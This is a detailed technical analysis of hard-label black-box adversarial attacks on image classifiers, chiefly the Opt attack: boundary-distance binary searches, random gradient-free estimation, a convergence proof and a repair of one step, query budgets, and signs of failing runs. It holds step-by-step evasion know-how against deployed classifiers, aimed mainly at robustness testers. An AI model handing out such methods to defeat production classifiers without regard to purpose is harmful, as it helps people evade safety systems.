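Some attacks avoid measuring the distance in every direction they try. *RayS* (2020) first tests a new direction at the best distance found so far, and runs a binary search only if the label there is wrong. A direction that is no improvement usually takes one query. In *ADBA* (2024), Wang, Zuo and colleagues compare two directions by testing both at the same distance. If only one of them gives a wrong label, that one is better. If both do, the attack tries a shorter distance, and if neither does, a longer one. Choosing the test distances from the typical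 spread of boundary distances reduces the average to four queries per comparison. Wang and colleagues argue that exact measurements are wasted early on, when every direction is still poor. But a comparison shows only which direction is better, and the Opt attack also needs the size of the difference.

### Missed crossings

Everything so far assumes that the label changes only once within the bracket. If it changes more than once, the binary search still finds a crossing from the original label to a wrong one, but that crossing may not be the nearest.

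Suppose a ray passes through a thin adversarial slice between 0.62 and 0.65 before it reaches the main boundary at 1.023. The true g(θ) is 0.62. With α = 0.1, the slow search tests 0.6 and 0.7, gets the original label both times, and ends up at 1.023. A slice this thin at a random position has a 30% chance of containing a test point. Repeating the measurement gives the same wrong answer, but changing α may reveal the slice. The miss can also show up when θ turns and the slice moves onto a test point, because the measured distance then suddenly falls by more than a third although the boundary has barely moved.

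The fast search can miss much larger regions, because it tests only points near v. Suppose the new ray crosses an adversarial region from 0.70 to 0.80, and then the main boundary at 1.023. Starting from v = 1, the search makes the same 13 queries as before and returns 1.023, but it would have returned 0.70 if it had started from v = 0.75. A measured distance that changes with the starting value is a clear sign that the search has missed a region.

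Wang and colleagues in effect give two definitions of the boundary distance. One matches g(θ), and the other allows any distance at which the label turns wrong after a stretch of original labels. The two agree only if the ray crosses into a wrong region once. The fast search meets only the looser definition, although the attack is supposed to minimise g(θ). Following a single boundary helps with estimating derivatives, because the measured distance stays smooth in places where g jumps, but it can also make the attack miss a 30% improvement. Running the slow search once along the final direction would check for this and add few queries.

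In both examples, the returned point fools the classifier, so its distortion is a valid upper bound. A ray that no longer meets its target region is a bigger problem for the query budget. In a targeted attack, the released code keeps increasing the distance by 1% until it exceeds 100. From a starting distance of 1, this takes 463 queries, and the code then returns infinity. The untargeted version has no such limit, so its search can continue indefinitely.

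### Models that give random labels

Some models return different labels for the same input, often because their designers added randomness as a defence. A binary search doesn't repeat earlier queries, so one false label can spoil the measurement.

If query 5 in the example falsely returns a label other than the original, the far end moves to 1.01515. Every later midpoint is then on the near side of the boundary and gets the original label, so the search returns 1.01515. This distance is too short by about 80τ, and the point there doesn't fool the classifier. If query 7 falsely returns the original label instead, the search returns 1.02657, which is too long but still adversarial. An attack that keeps the shortest distances will therefore tend to keep those that are too short because of a false label.

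If every reply has an independent 5% chance of being reversed, all 13 are correct only 51% of the time. Querying each point three times and taking the majority raises this to 91% but takes 39 queries. Majority voting works less well against defences that add noise to the input, because the binary search makes most of its queries close to the boundary, where the two labels are almost equally likely.

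In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured how much randomly replacing some of a classifier's labels harms HopSkipJump, another label-only attack that relies on binary search. They used a small classifier of handwritten digits. The figures are median L2 distances divided by the square root of the number of input dimensions.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
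|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Some of the damage comes from HopSkipJump's gradient estimates, which false labels also disturb. PopSkipJump, the attack proposed in the same paper, replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows a single S-shaped curve along the line, and estimates the curve's centre, its steepness and the amount of noise. It places each query where the label should be most informative. This method copes with random labels, but it still assumes that the line crosses the decision boundary only once.

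Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested several randomised defences of the time and found that they offered almost no extra protection against label-only attacks. Long distances measured on a randomised model may therefore only mean that the search failed. A tester can check for this by measuring the same direction several times from the same v. The results are identical if the model's labels are fixed, but false labels scatter them by much more than τ. Another sign of a failed search is a long run of halvings that all go the same way, which happens after a false label.

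### Inputs that leave the pixel range

When a ray leaves the valid pixel range, the measured distance depends on the software. In the two-pixel example, with the boundary at 2a + b = 1.5 and x0 at (0.20, 0.30), a ray in the direction (1, 20) reaches b = 1 just before it meets the boundary.

| Values above 1 | Measured distance | Input that fools the classifier | Its distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
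| allowed | 0.728 | (0.236, 1.027), not a valid image | 0.728 |
| the ray ends there | infinite | none | |
| clipped to 1 | 1.001 | (0.250, 1.000) | 0.702 |

When the software clips, b stays at 1 while a keeps rising, so the path bends. The search still records λ, the distance along the straight ray, which here is 43% more than the actual distortion. The attack therefore undervalues directions that push many pixels to their limits. Once every pixel that θ changes has reached its limit, increasing λ no longer changes the input, so if the label hasn't changed by then, a search without a cap never ends.

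The search functions in *batch_attack.py* pass x0 + λθ to the model without clipping it, and the code computes the final distortion from the same unclipped point. If the model's prediction function clips its inputs, the reported distortion can be too large. If nothing clips them, the result may not be a valid image. A tester can check for both problems by clipping the final input, querying the model with it once more and measuring its distance from x0.

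## Estimating the derivative along random directions

The attacker needs the gradient of g to know how to turn θ to bring the boundary closer. A single measurement gives only the distance in one direction, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the gradient from pairs of measured distances. They use the random gradient-free (RGF) estimator from Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny's 2017 work on minimising functions without derivatives. They also tried changing one coordinate at a time, but random directions worked better in practice.

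### From differences to a gradient

The attacker draws a random vector u, whose d entries are independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, and measures the distance along θ and along θ + βu. The estimate is

ĝ = [ (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β ] · u.

The fraction approximates the directional derivative ∇g(θ) · u, the rate at which the distance changes as θ moves along u. Multiplying this rate by u gives the estimate, a vector that points along u if the distance grows in that direction and opposite to u if it shrinks. The attacker then moves θ opposite to the estimate.

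A single estimate always lies along the line of u, whatever the gradient's direction, but the average over many draws of u is the gradient. When β is very small, coordinate i of the estimate is the sum, over all j, of ∂g/∂θⱼ times uⱼuᵢ. The entries of u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so uⱼuᵢ averages 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are the same, and the average of the sum is ∂g/∂θᵢ.

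In the two-pixel example, the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, has a boundary distance of 0.377 and a gradient of (−0.089, 0.089). Four random draws could give these estimates:

| u | Slope along u | Slope times u |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.5) | −0.116 | (−0.092, 0.058) |
| (−0.3, −1.2) | −0.080 | (0.024, 0.096) |
| (1.1, 0.4) | −0.062 | (−0.068, −0.025) |
| (−0.6, 0.9) | 0.133 | (−0.080, 0.120) |
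| Average | | (−0.054, 0.062) |

No single estimate is close to the gradient, and two of them have a coordinate with the wrong sign. Their average points in almost the same direction as the gradient but is about a third too short. A step in the opposite direction to the average raises the share of a and lowers that of b, which turns θ towards the best direction, (2, 1).

### The function the estimator really follows

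In practice, β is not vanishingly small, and the estimator then averages to the gradient of a slightly different function. This is the smoothed distance

g_β(θ) = average of g(θ + βu) over all u,

which replaces each value of g by an average over nearby directions.

The connection comes from writing the average as an integral. With w = θ + βu, the integral adds up g(w) over all w, weighted by a bell curve of width β centred on θ. The vector θ now appears only in the bell curve, so the attacker can differentiate g_β without differentiating g. The derivative of the bell curve is the curve itself multiplied by (w − θ)/β², which equals u/β. Therefore

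∇g_β(θ) = average of g(θ + βu) · u/β.

Since u averages to zero, subtracting g(θ) inside the average doesn't change its value, and the result is exactly the average of ĝ. With a small number of draws, however, the subtraction greatly reduces the noise. Without it, each estimate would be u multiplied by the whole distance divided by β, and the noise would hide the useful differences in distance.

At a kink, g has no gradient, but the smoothed function g_β does, and its slope there is the average of the slopes on the two sides. Smoothing also turns a jump of height J into a slope of up to J/(β√(2π)), or about 80J at β = 0.005, the value used in the Opt paper.

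If g is infinite in some directions, g_β is technically infinite everywhere, because a normally distributed u can produce any trial direction. This doesn't matter in practice when θ has length 1 and points 60° away from the shortest path to a flat boundary, because a trial direction would miss the boundary only if the component of u along that path were at least 100 standard deviations from its mean.

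### Why the estimate is so noisy

If β is small enough for the fraction to equal ∇g · u, the estimate is ‖∇g‖ u₁u, with the gradient's direction as the first axis. Its squared length averages ‖∇g‖² times the average of u₁²(u₁² + … + u_d²). The first term in the brackets contributes 3 and each of the others contributes 1, for a total of d + 2. (In their proof, Cheng and colleagues use Nesterov and Spokoiny's bound of d + 4.) For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the estimate's root-mean-square length is about 55 times the length of the gradient. Almost all of the estimate is perpendicular to the gradient, and this part cancels only when many draws are averaged.

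Cheng and colleagues found a single estimate "very noisy" in high dimensions and averaged q = 20 of them in all their experiments. The accuracy of such an average follows from the same choice of axes. Let S be the sum of the q squared values of u₁. Apart from a common factor, the average estimate has a component S along the gradient, and each of its other d − 1 components is a normal random number with variance S. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore

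cos² = S / (S + C),

where C is a sum of d − 1 squared standard normal numbers, independent of S. Its mean is exactly q/(q + d − 1), which is about q/d when q is much smaller than d. The square roots of these means are as follows.

| Directions q | Handwritten digits (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 268,203) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.0043 |
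| 20 | 0.158 | 0.080 | 0.0086 |
| 100 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.0193 |

A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of more than 85°. Reaching 60° on CIFAR-10 would take about 1,000 directions per estimate.

No other way of combining the same 20 directions would do much better than simple averaging. Ma and colleagues state that the best estimate from q vectors is the projection of the true gradient onto the subspace they span. The squared cosine between this projection and the true gradient averages q/d, since each of q perpendicular coordinates contributes 1/d on average. With q = 20, that is 0.00651, compared with 0.00647 for simple averaging. The difference becomes large only when q approaches d. With 3,072 random directions, simple averaging gives a cosine of about 0.71, while the projection recovers the gradient exactly.

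An attacker could measure the derivative along all d coordinates one by one. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* reports that direct gradient estimation takes about as many queries as the input has dimensions when the model returns scores. When the model returns only labels, each value requires a distance evaluation, which takes c queries. At c = 13, one full gradient on CIFAR-10 would take almost 40,000 queries, compared with 273 for an estimate from 20 random directions.

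### How a poor estimate still shortens the distance

If the measurements are exact, a step against the RGF estimate never starts uphill. Each term in the estimate is a random direction multiplied by the slope along it, so the term's inner product with the gradient is the slope squared, which can't be negative. Even a very poor estimate therefore allows some improvement if the step is short enough.

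On a flat boundary, the improvement has a simple form. Let γ be the cosine between the estimate and the gradient, and let θ have length 1. A step of length s against the estimate moves θ by γs towards the shortest way out, and the rest of the step goes sideways, which only lengthens θ. The best step has length γ tan φ, and the new angle φ′ satisfies

sin² φ′ = (1 − γ²) sin² φ.

With q = 20 on CIFAR-10, each iteration reduces sin² φ by about 0.65%. Starting from 60°, where g is twice the shortest distance r, the attack would reduce g to 1.48r after 50 iterations and 1.19r after 146 if it always found the best step length. Those 146 iterations take 3,066 distance evaluations, plus the ones used to choose the step length. With almost the same number, an attacker could measure the whole gradient and reach r in a single step, because the boundary is flat, but would see no improvement until the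 last coordinate was measured. The random method gives a better example after almost every iteration. It also updates its gradient estimate as θ turns, which matters when the boundary isn't flat.

After N iterations, sin² φ has fallen to about exp(−Nq/d) times its initial value. The product Nq is the total number of random directions, so it makes little difference whether the attack uses them in many small groups or a few large ones. This is also why the early stages agree with Fawzi and colleagues' √(d/m) rule for combinations of m random directions.

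### Choosing β and τ together

The attack divides a small difference between two distances by the small number β, which magnifies any error in the distances. For the flat boundary with r = 1 and φ = 60°, the gradient has size 3.46 when θ has length 1. On CIFAR-10, a typical u of length 1 has a component of 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018 along the gradient, so the slope the attacker must measure is about 0.06. At β = 0.005, the two distances differ by only about 0.0003.

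Since each measured distance is too long by up to τ, the difference between two of them can be wrong by up to τ in either direction, and the slope by up to τ/β. With τ = 0.0001 and β = 0.005, the largest possible error is 0.02, a third of the typical slope. (The usual error is less than half as large, since the two overshoots partly cancel.)

A larger β reduces this error but increases another. Most of u is perpendicular both to θ and to the shortest way out. Moving θ that way makes the ray slant more without bringing it nearer to the boundary, and raises the distance by about gβ²/2 whichever way u points. This adds gβ/2 to every measured slope. With g = 2, the two errors are:

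| Difference step β | Largest error from τ = 0.0001 | Error from the slant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The combined error is smallest at β = √(2τ/g), where it equals √(2τg). In this example, that β is 0.01, so the paper's 0.005 is a reasonable choice. Halving this minimum error requires a tolerance four times smaller, which adds only two queries to each distance evaluation.

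If the slopes have typical size s, an error of e in them divides the average cosine by about √(1 + e²/s²). At 60°, even the largest error from τ lowers the average cosine by only 5%, because the random choice of directions adds much more noise. The error matters more as the attack succeeds. At φ = 10°, the gradient has shrunk to 0.18 and the typical slope to 0.003, so the same 0.02 error would cut the average cosine from 0.08 to 0.013. Raising β wouldn't help, since the error from the slant is already 0.0025. Both β and τ need to fall as the direction improves, but Cheng and colleagues kept β fixed throughout.

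The scale of the distances also matters. A value of r = 1 is typical for handwritten digits, but Cheng and colleagues reached average distortions of about 0.15 on CIFAR-10. With r = 0.15 and φ = 60°, the typical slope is 0.009, less than half the largest error in the first example. In *batch_attack.py*, τ is 0.00001 and β is 0.001, so the error can reach 0.01, about as large as the slope. Using the paper's β of 0.005 with the same τ would reduce the maximum error to 0.002 without extra queries.

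### The length of u

The calculations above assumed that u has length 1, but the Opt paper draws it from a normal distribution and doesn't mention rescaling it. Without rescaling, u has a length of about √d. With β = 0.005, the length of βu is then about 0.14 for handwritten digits, 0.28 for CIFAR-10 and 2.6 for ImageNet. If θ has length 1, the change on ImageNet, which is meant to be small, is longer than θ and turns θ by about 69°.

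Such a large turn makes the estimate nearly useless. On the flat boundary with r = 1 and φ = 60°, the distance rises from 2 to about 5.5 for practically every u. The part that depends on u, and so contains information about the gradient, is only about 0.06. The problem is worse early in the attack. A typical random direction on ImageNet has a cosine of 0.0019 with the shortest path to the boundary, and adding βu changes that component of θ by about 0.005 up or down. About a third of the trial directions would then point away from the boundary and have an infinite distance.

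The problem is less extreme on CIFAR-10, and therefore harder to notice. The distance rises by about 0.075 whatever u is, while the useful part of the change is about 0.017. With 20 directions, the average cosine falls from 0.08 to about 0.018, according to the formula for slope errors. The attack would still make progress, but about as slowly as if it used a single direction.

*batch_attack.py* avoids this problem. The code divides u by its length, adds βu to θ, rescales the result to length 1, and divides the difference in distance by the length of the move it actually made. It also differs from the paper in using one random direction per iteration instead of 20, and a β of 0.001. The instructions in *Implementations of the blackbox attack algorithms in Pytorch* use a different script, *blackbox_attack.py*, so a tester who follows them should check how that file scales u.

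Rescaling u also changes the length of the estimate. The average of (∇g · u)u over vectors of length 1 is ∇g/d instead of ∇g. The average still points the same way, but a step size that suits one version will be wrong by a factor of d for the other.

Leaving u unscaled does no harm if the code also leaves θ unscaled. The attack draws its initial θ from a normal distribution too, so βu is again only 0.5% as long as θ. The problem arises when the code rescales θ but not u. Someone could easily make this mistake by following the printed pseudocode and then correcting its last line, where θ has to have length 1.

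### How many directions to use

Cheng and colleagues tested six values of q with a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They report the average distortion and the average number of queries.

| Directions q | Average distortion | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0525 | 9,820 |
| 5 | 1.0550 | 59,901 |
| 10 | 1.0345 | 63,652 |
| 15 | 1.0257 | 71,045 |
| 20 | 1.0112 | 126,486 |
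| 25 | 1.0098 | 146,516 |

The distortion falls with every increase in q, but the later rows also use many more queries, so the table can't show which q is best for a given budget. Increasing q from 20 to 25 directions takes 16% more queries and reduces the distortion by 0.14%.

The paper's main results allow a fairer comparison, because they include the attack with q = 20 at smaller budgets. It reached an average distortion of 1.049 after 51,683 queries, slightly better than q = 5 after 59,901. Linear interpolation between that result and the final one, at 126,486 queries, gives 1.043 at the budget used for q = 10 and 1.039 at the budget used for q = 15. The attacks with q = 10 and q = 15 both did better than these estimates. But distortion usually falls quickly at first and slowly later, so the real curve for q = 20 probably lies below the line, and the data don't establish which of the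 three values is best.

That is roughly what to expect from a flat boundary, where progress depends on the total number of random directions. A larger q saves queries mainly because each iteration measures g(θ) once and searches for a step size, however many directions it samples. Measuring g(θ) takes half of the distance evaluations in an estimate when q = 1, but only one in 21 when q = 20.

The run with q = 1 stopped after fewer than 10,000 queries, which may partly explain its apparent failure. Cheng and colleagues don't say why it stopped, but the attack may have a rule that ends it when an iteration brings little improvement. With a single direction, the expected improvement per iteration is about a twentieth of that with 20, so such a rule would end the attack much earlier.

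The choice of 20 also reflects the large number of queries that a full distance evaluation takes. Sign-OPT needs only one query per random direction, so the test doesn't show which q is best for that method.

### A bound on the number of iterations

Nesterov and Spokoiny's analysis assumes exact function values, which a binary search can't provide. Cheng and colleagues extended it to distances with a limited error, and described the result in July 2018 as the first guaranteed convergence rate for a hard-label attack. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

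- The gradient of g changes at a limited rate: ‖∇g(θ) − ∇g(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for some constant L.
- The difference step satisfies β ≤ δ/(dL), where δ is the gradient size the attacker aims for.
- The error in each distance, which τ controls, is at most of order βδ².

Under these conditions, the attack needs at most on the order of d/δ² iterations to bring the squared size of the gradient, averaged over the iterations and the random draws, down to δ² or less. The 2019 version also requires the lowest value of g to be finite. Because g is a distance and can't be negative, this only rules out the case where no ray reaches a suitable label.

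The proof tracks how g_β changes at each iteration. If the estimate were exact, a short step against it would lower g_β in proportion to the squared gradient. But noise makes the step's squared length about d times larger than it would be with the true gradient, and the limit on curvature allows g_β to rise in proportion to that squared length. Cheng and colleagues therefore multiply the estimate by a very small step size, 1/(4(d + 4)L). The expected fall per iteration is then half of this step size times the squared gradient, apart from terms that depend on β and τ. The total fall can't exceed the difference between the starting distance and the shortest one, so the gradient can't stay large for long. The factor d in the theorem comes from the small step size, which is needed because of the noise.

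The condition on β is much stricter than the value in the experiments. On the flat boundary with r = 1, L must be at least 14 to cover a direction at 60°. For CIFAR-10 and a target of δ = 0.5, β could then be at most 0.000012, about 430 times smaller than 0.005. A difference step this small keeps βu short even when u has length √d, so the theorem doesn't suffer from the scaling problem. It also forces τ down to about 0.000003, but a tight tolerance is cheap. Tightening it from 0.0001 takes about five more halvings. (Cheng and colleagues write that binary search reaches the necessary precision in O(log δ) steps, by which they must mean log(1/δ), as δ is small.)

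The number of iterations is a bigger problem. In the same example, the main term of the bound alone comes to about 1.4 million iterations. Each iteration takes two distance evaluations, and each evaluation takes multiple queries, so the total is more than 30 million queries for one image. Cheng and colleagues capped their attacks at one million. The bound is useful for estimating how the work grows with the number of dimensions, but not for setting a query budget.

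Theorem 1 assumes a fixed step size and one random direction per iteration, but the experiments use 20 directions and search for the step size. Cheng and colleagues write that the proof extends naturally to q directions. This is plausible, since averaging over q directions reduces the squared length of the noise by a factor of q and allows a longer step. As long as q is much smaller than d, the attack should take about 1/q as many iterations, but each iteration takes q + 1 distance evaluations instead of 2.

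Even with enough queries, the attack isn't guaranteed to find a good adversarial example. A small gradient means that turning θ slightly no longer helps much, which is also true at a worse local minimum, such as one where the boundary is at distance 1.2 when the nearest boundary is at distance 1. The theorem also bounds an average over all iterations, so the gradient must have been small at some point but not necessarily at the end, and the printed algorithm returns the last θ. An attacker who wants the smallest distortion can instead keep the direction with the shortest distance found so far, which needs no extra queries.

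The smoothness assumption is the weakest part. Because the gradient grows as θ gets shorter, the assumption makes sense only where θ keeps a reasonable length and the boundary distance changes smoothly. A smooth boundary isn't enough to guarantee that the method converges, although Cheng and colleagues claimed in 2018 that it was. The disc-shaped region in the earlier example has a smooth boundary, but g still jumps at its edge.

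Cheng and colleagues give a weaker bound, of order d²/δ³ iterations, for functions with kinks, without writing out a proof. Neither bound applies where g jumps. Smoothing g doesn't fix this, because a smaller β makes the smoothed jump steeper, and if g jumps to infinity, the smoothed function isn't finite.

### A missing step in the proof

Near the end of the proof, Cheng and colleagues bound the average squared gradient of g_β from above. One term of the bound comes from measurement error and contains the average size of the same gradient, multiplied by δ². They then write that "clearly" this average size is at most δ². They don't derive this, and it doesn't follow from anything before it. The claim is close to the theorem's own conclusion, and for δ below 1 it is stronger, since the theorem only gives a typical gradient size of δ.

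The statement is also false as written, because it has no condition on the number of iterations. With a single iteration, it would mean that the gradient is already tiny at the starting direction, but on the flat boundary at 60° it is 3.46. The same step appears in the 2018 preprint and the 2019 conference version. The last inequality also omits a factor of √d/(4(d + 4)L) from the measurement-error term, which makes the term much larger than it should be.

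The theorem survives, however, because a short argument can replace the faulty step. Let G be the size of the gradient of g_β, and let ε be the largest error in one measured distance. The difference between two distances is then wrong by at most 2ε. This adds an error of at most 2ε/β, multiplied by u, to the estimate. What matters for progress is the part of this error that lies along the gradient. For a normal random vector, the component along any fixed direction has an average absolute size of √(2/π), or about 0.8. Measurement errors can therefore reduce the expected progress, per unit of step size, by at most

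1.6 (ε/β) G.

For any two numbers a and b, ab is at most a²/4 + b². Taking a = G and b = 1.6ε/β shows that the loss is at most

G²/4 + 2.6 (ε/β)².

The proof guarantees progress of G²/2 per unit of step size, so subtracting the first term leaves G²/4. The theorem requires ε to be of order βδ², which makes the second term of order δ⁴, smaller than the target of δ² for any δ below 1. The number of iterations is still of order d/δ², with a constant about twice as large. The argument needs no tighter tolerance, but it relies on the same smoothness assumption as the rest of the proof.

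## Running the attack and counting its queries

The complete attack repeatedly measures distances, estimates a gradient and turns θ until it runs out of queries. The procedure below uses the settings from the 2019 version of the Opt paper and scales θ and every random direction to length 1.

1. Choose a starting direction θ. For an untargeted attack, measure the boundary distance along 100 random directions and keep the direction with the shortest. For a targeted attack, point θ from x0 towards an image of the target class.
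2. Measure the distance along θ + βu for q = 20 random directions u, with β = 0.005, and average the 20 gradient estimates to get ĝ.
3. Measure the distance along θ − ηĝ for several step sizes η.
4. If the best of these distances is shorter than the current one, move θ there and rescale it to length 1. Otherwise, keep the old θ.
5. Go back to step 2, or stop and return x0 + g(θ)θ.

The distance measured for the winning step serves as g(θ) in the next iteration, so the attack doesn't have to measure it again.

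### Where to start

The 100 random starts appear only in the 2019 version of the paper. In July 2018, Cheng and colleagues listed just two implementation details, averaging over 20 directions and the line search. The results for the Opt attack are the same in both versions, so either the original experiments already used the random starts or the published figures come from runs without them.

Cheng and colleagues write that a good start leads to a smaller final distortion for a limited number of extra queries, but they show no results without one. On a flat boundary, the benefit would be tiny. For CIFAR-10, the median random direction that reaches the boundary does so at 82 times the shortest distance, r, and the best of 100 does so at about 22r. A single iteration with 20 directions and the best possible step would reduce these distances to about 12r and 11r. One iteration from the median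 direction would therefore get closer than choosing the best of 100 random directions. If the random starts help more than that in practice, it is probably because real classifiers have several boundaries, and the start affects which one the attack reaches. An attacker worried about reaching a worse boundary could instead run the attack from a few very different directions and keep the best result, but each run would then get only part of the available queries.

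Choosing a starting direction can also take many queries. If r is 0.1, the median distance is 8.2, and a slow search in steps of 0.1 takes 82 queries to cover it. The search also needs an upper limit, for directions that never reach the boundary. Screening each new direction with one query at the best distance found so far, as *RayS* does, takes far fewer queries. In a random sequence of 100 directions, only about five are better than all the earlier ones, so the whole selection takes around 200 queries once the attack has found one direction with a finite distance.

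A targeted attack needs at least one image of the target class and can choose among several. In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng and colleagues used 100 training images of the target class to find the starting direction. An attacker without the training data would have to collect suitable images elsewhere. Extra effort at this stage seems to help targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. *CGBA* (2023) describes a label-only attack that uses additional queries to find a better initial boundary point, and reports that this considerably improves its targeted results.

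### How far to turn

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues choose the step size η by a backtracking line search, which typically tries a long step first and shortens it until the distance falls. They accept the extra queries because the search makes the attack more stable and avoids tuning η by hand.

The flat boundary shows why a fixed η works badly. Dividing the best step length, γ tan φ, by the typical length of ĝ gives the best step size. When u has length 1 and q is much smaller than d, it is approximately

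η = q / g(θ).

As the distance falls from 22r to r, the best η grows by a factor of 22. The best η also differs between images, because their shortest distances differ.

This formula is safer for choosing the first trial step in a backtracking search than as a replacement for the line search. Without a search, an attacker could measure only the distance at the new direction, but the step may make that distance longer because real boundaries bend and errors in the measured slopes require shorter steps.

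The line search can also take fewer queries, because the same one-query test rejects any step that doesn't shorten the distance. If a full distance evaluation takes 13 queries, a line search with four failed trials and one success takes 17 queries instead of 65.

The update in step 4 uses only the latest gradient estimate. Xu and colleagues also keep a running record of earlier steps and estimate the gradient at a direction further along the same path. This can carry useful information from one noisy estimate to the next.

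### When to stop

The attack can stop after any iteration, since the classifier already misclassifies x0 + g(θ)θ. Cheng and colleagues varied the stopping conditions to get results at different numbers of queries.

A fixed query budget is the best choice for comparing attacks, because every attack gets the same number of queries. If the tester only wants to know whether the distortion can fall below some threshold, stopping at the threshold saves queries. Stopping when progress slows is riskier. On a flat boundary with d = 3,072 and q = 20, a rule that stops once an iteration shortens the distance by less than 0.1% would end the attack at a distance of about 1.14r. With q = 1, the same rule would end it at about 2.7r, because each iteration makes less progress. A tester who uses such a rule should apply it to the improvement over a few thousand queries instead of over one iteration.

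### The queries in one iteration

Suppose each distance evaluation takes 13 queries, as in the worked example of the fast search, and the line search tries five steps.

| Part of the iteration | Distance evaluations | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 20 | 260 | 80% |
| Line search | 5 | 65 | 20% |
| Total | 25 | 325 | 100% |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 40,941 queries for their shortest untargeted attack on CIFAR-10. At 325 queries per iteration, that is about 126 iterations, not counting the queries for the starting directions. The gradient estimate uses most of the queries in each iteration, mainly for the binary searches that locate 20 boundaries precisely.

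The paper doesn't give the actual number of iterations, which may have been quite different because distance evaluations take fewer queries as the distance shrinks. At 10 queries per evaluation, the same total number of queries would allow 164 iterations.

With s trial steps in the line search and c queries per distance evaluation, one iteration takes

(q + s) · c

queries. The following table keeps s = 5, c = 13 and the budget of 40,941 queries, and changes q. The last column is for a flat boundary with d = 3,072, a start at almost 90° from the shortest way out, and the best possible step in each iteration.

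| Directions q | Queries per iteration | Iterations | Random directions in total | Distance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 525 | 525 | 2.52r |
| 5 | 130 | 315 | 1,575 | 1.58r |
| 10 | 195 | 210 | 2,100 | 1.42r |
| 20 | 325 | 126 | 2,519 | 1.34r |
| 50 | 715 | 57 | 2,863 | 1.29r |
| 100 | 1,365 | 30 | 2,999 | 1.27r |

A very small q wastes queries on line searches. Raising q above about 20 saves few additional queries and makes the attack update θ less often. Real attacks progress more slowly than you would expect from the last column. After 40,941 queries, the average distortion was still about twice that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has full access to the model.

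The tolerance τ has a smaller effect on the total. In the worked example, reducing τ from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raises c from 13 to 16, so an iteration takes 400 queries and the budget allows 102 iterations. Raising τ to 0.001 lowers c to 9 and allows 182 iterations. But the extra iterations would be useless, because with this τ and β = 0.005, the error in each slope could be as large as 0.2, more than three times the typical slope at 60° when r is 1.

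The tester should count queries at the classifier, adding one each time the model receives an input, because the released code leaves some queries out of its own count. In the example, missing one query per distance evaluation would leave out 25 of the 325. The tester should also report the settings with the total. *RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, notes that parameters greatly affect an attack's power but that research papers rarely specify them. Even an accurate total may not reflect the real burden on the attacker. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) notes that a query flagged as harmful content can be far worse for an attacker than one that passes, for example by getting an account suspended.

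### Signs of a failing run

A run can go wrong without any error message and still return an adversarial example, so a tester who looks only at the final distortion may conclude that the model is robust.

The most common sign is that the distortion stops falling while the attack continues to use queries. θ may have reached a minimum, but the estimated gradient can also be mostly measurement error. The 20 measured differences usually show which explanation is right. When one widening step is enough, the fast search always repeatedly halves an interval equal to 1% of the current distance, so every difference is a whole number of final bracket widths. With a distance of 1 and τ = 0.0001, that width is about 0.00008. On the flat CIFAR-10 boundary at 60°, the typical difference is about 0.0003, or four widths. At 10°, it is 0.000016, so nearly all the differences are either zero or one width,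 and ĝ contains almost no information. A smaller τ fixes this but uses a few more queries per evaluation.

Sometimes the line search keeps returning a step of zero because no trial step shortens the distance. Where g is smooth, either the trial steps are too long or the slopes are wrong. The tester can first try much shorter steps, which takes few queries, and then draw new random directions. If neither works, θ may be at a kink where two boundaries meet, and it is better to restart from a different direction.

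The improvement can also be too small to detect. If r is 0.15 and τ is 0.0001, even an ideal iteration with 20 directions shortens the distance by less than τ once the attack is within 9% of the minimum. With τ = 0.00001, this happens only within about 1% of the minimum.

A sudden fall in the measured distance may mean that the ray has met a nearer adversarial region, but a single false label can produce the same result. Querying the returned point several times distinguishes the two cases. The attack isn't designed for models with random labels, and Maho and colleagues likewise restrict their black-box test to deterministic classifiers.

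A jump in distance along one of the 20 trial directions can ruin the estimate. Suppose the current distance is 1, and one trial ray narrowly misses the adversarial region and reaches a different one at distance 1.1. With β = 0.005, the measured slope is 20, more than 300 times the typical slope in the example at 60°. The average then points almost entirely along that direction. The tester can discard such outliers, or limit their size, before averaging.

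### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

In a laboratory test, the attack usually passes floating-point numbers directly to the model. A deployed system often accepts only image files, whose pixels have 256 possible values, spaced 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Maho and colleagues consider it a mistake to ignore this restriction, because an outsider can't submit unrounded numbers. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) warns that rounding or image compression easily removes the subtle changes some black-box attacks depend on.

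The Opt attack is especially vulnerable to rounding because its difference step is small. On CIFAR-10, β = 0.005 changes each number in the image by about 0.0001 at a distance of 1, which is less than a fortieth of the spacing between pixel values. If the unrounded values are spread evenly between those levels, rounding moves about 56 of the 3,072 numbers by a full level and leaves the rest unchanged. The image then changes by about 0.029 instead of 0.005, mostly in directions unrelated to u. On a flat boundary, the resulting error is about six times the typical change in distance that the attack is meant to measure.

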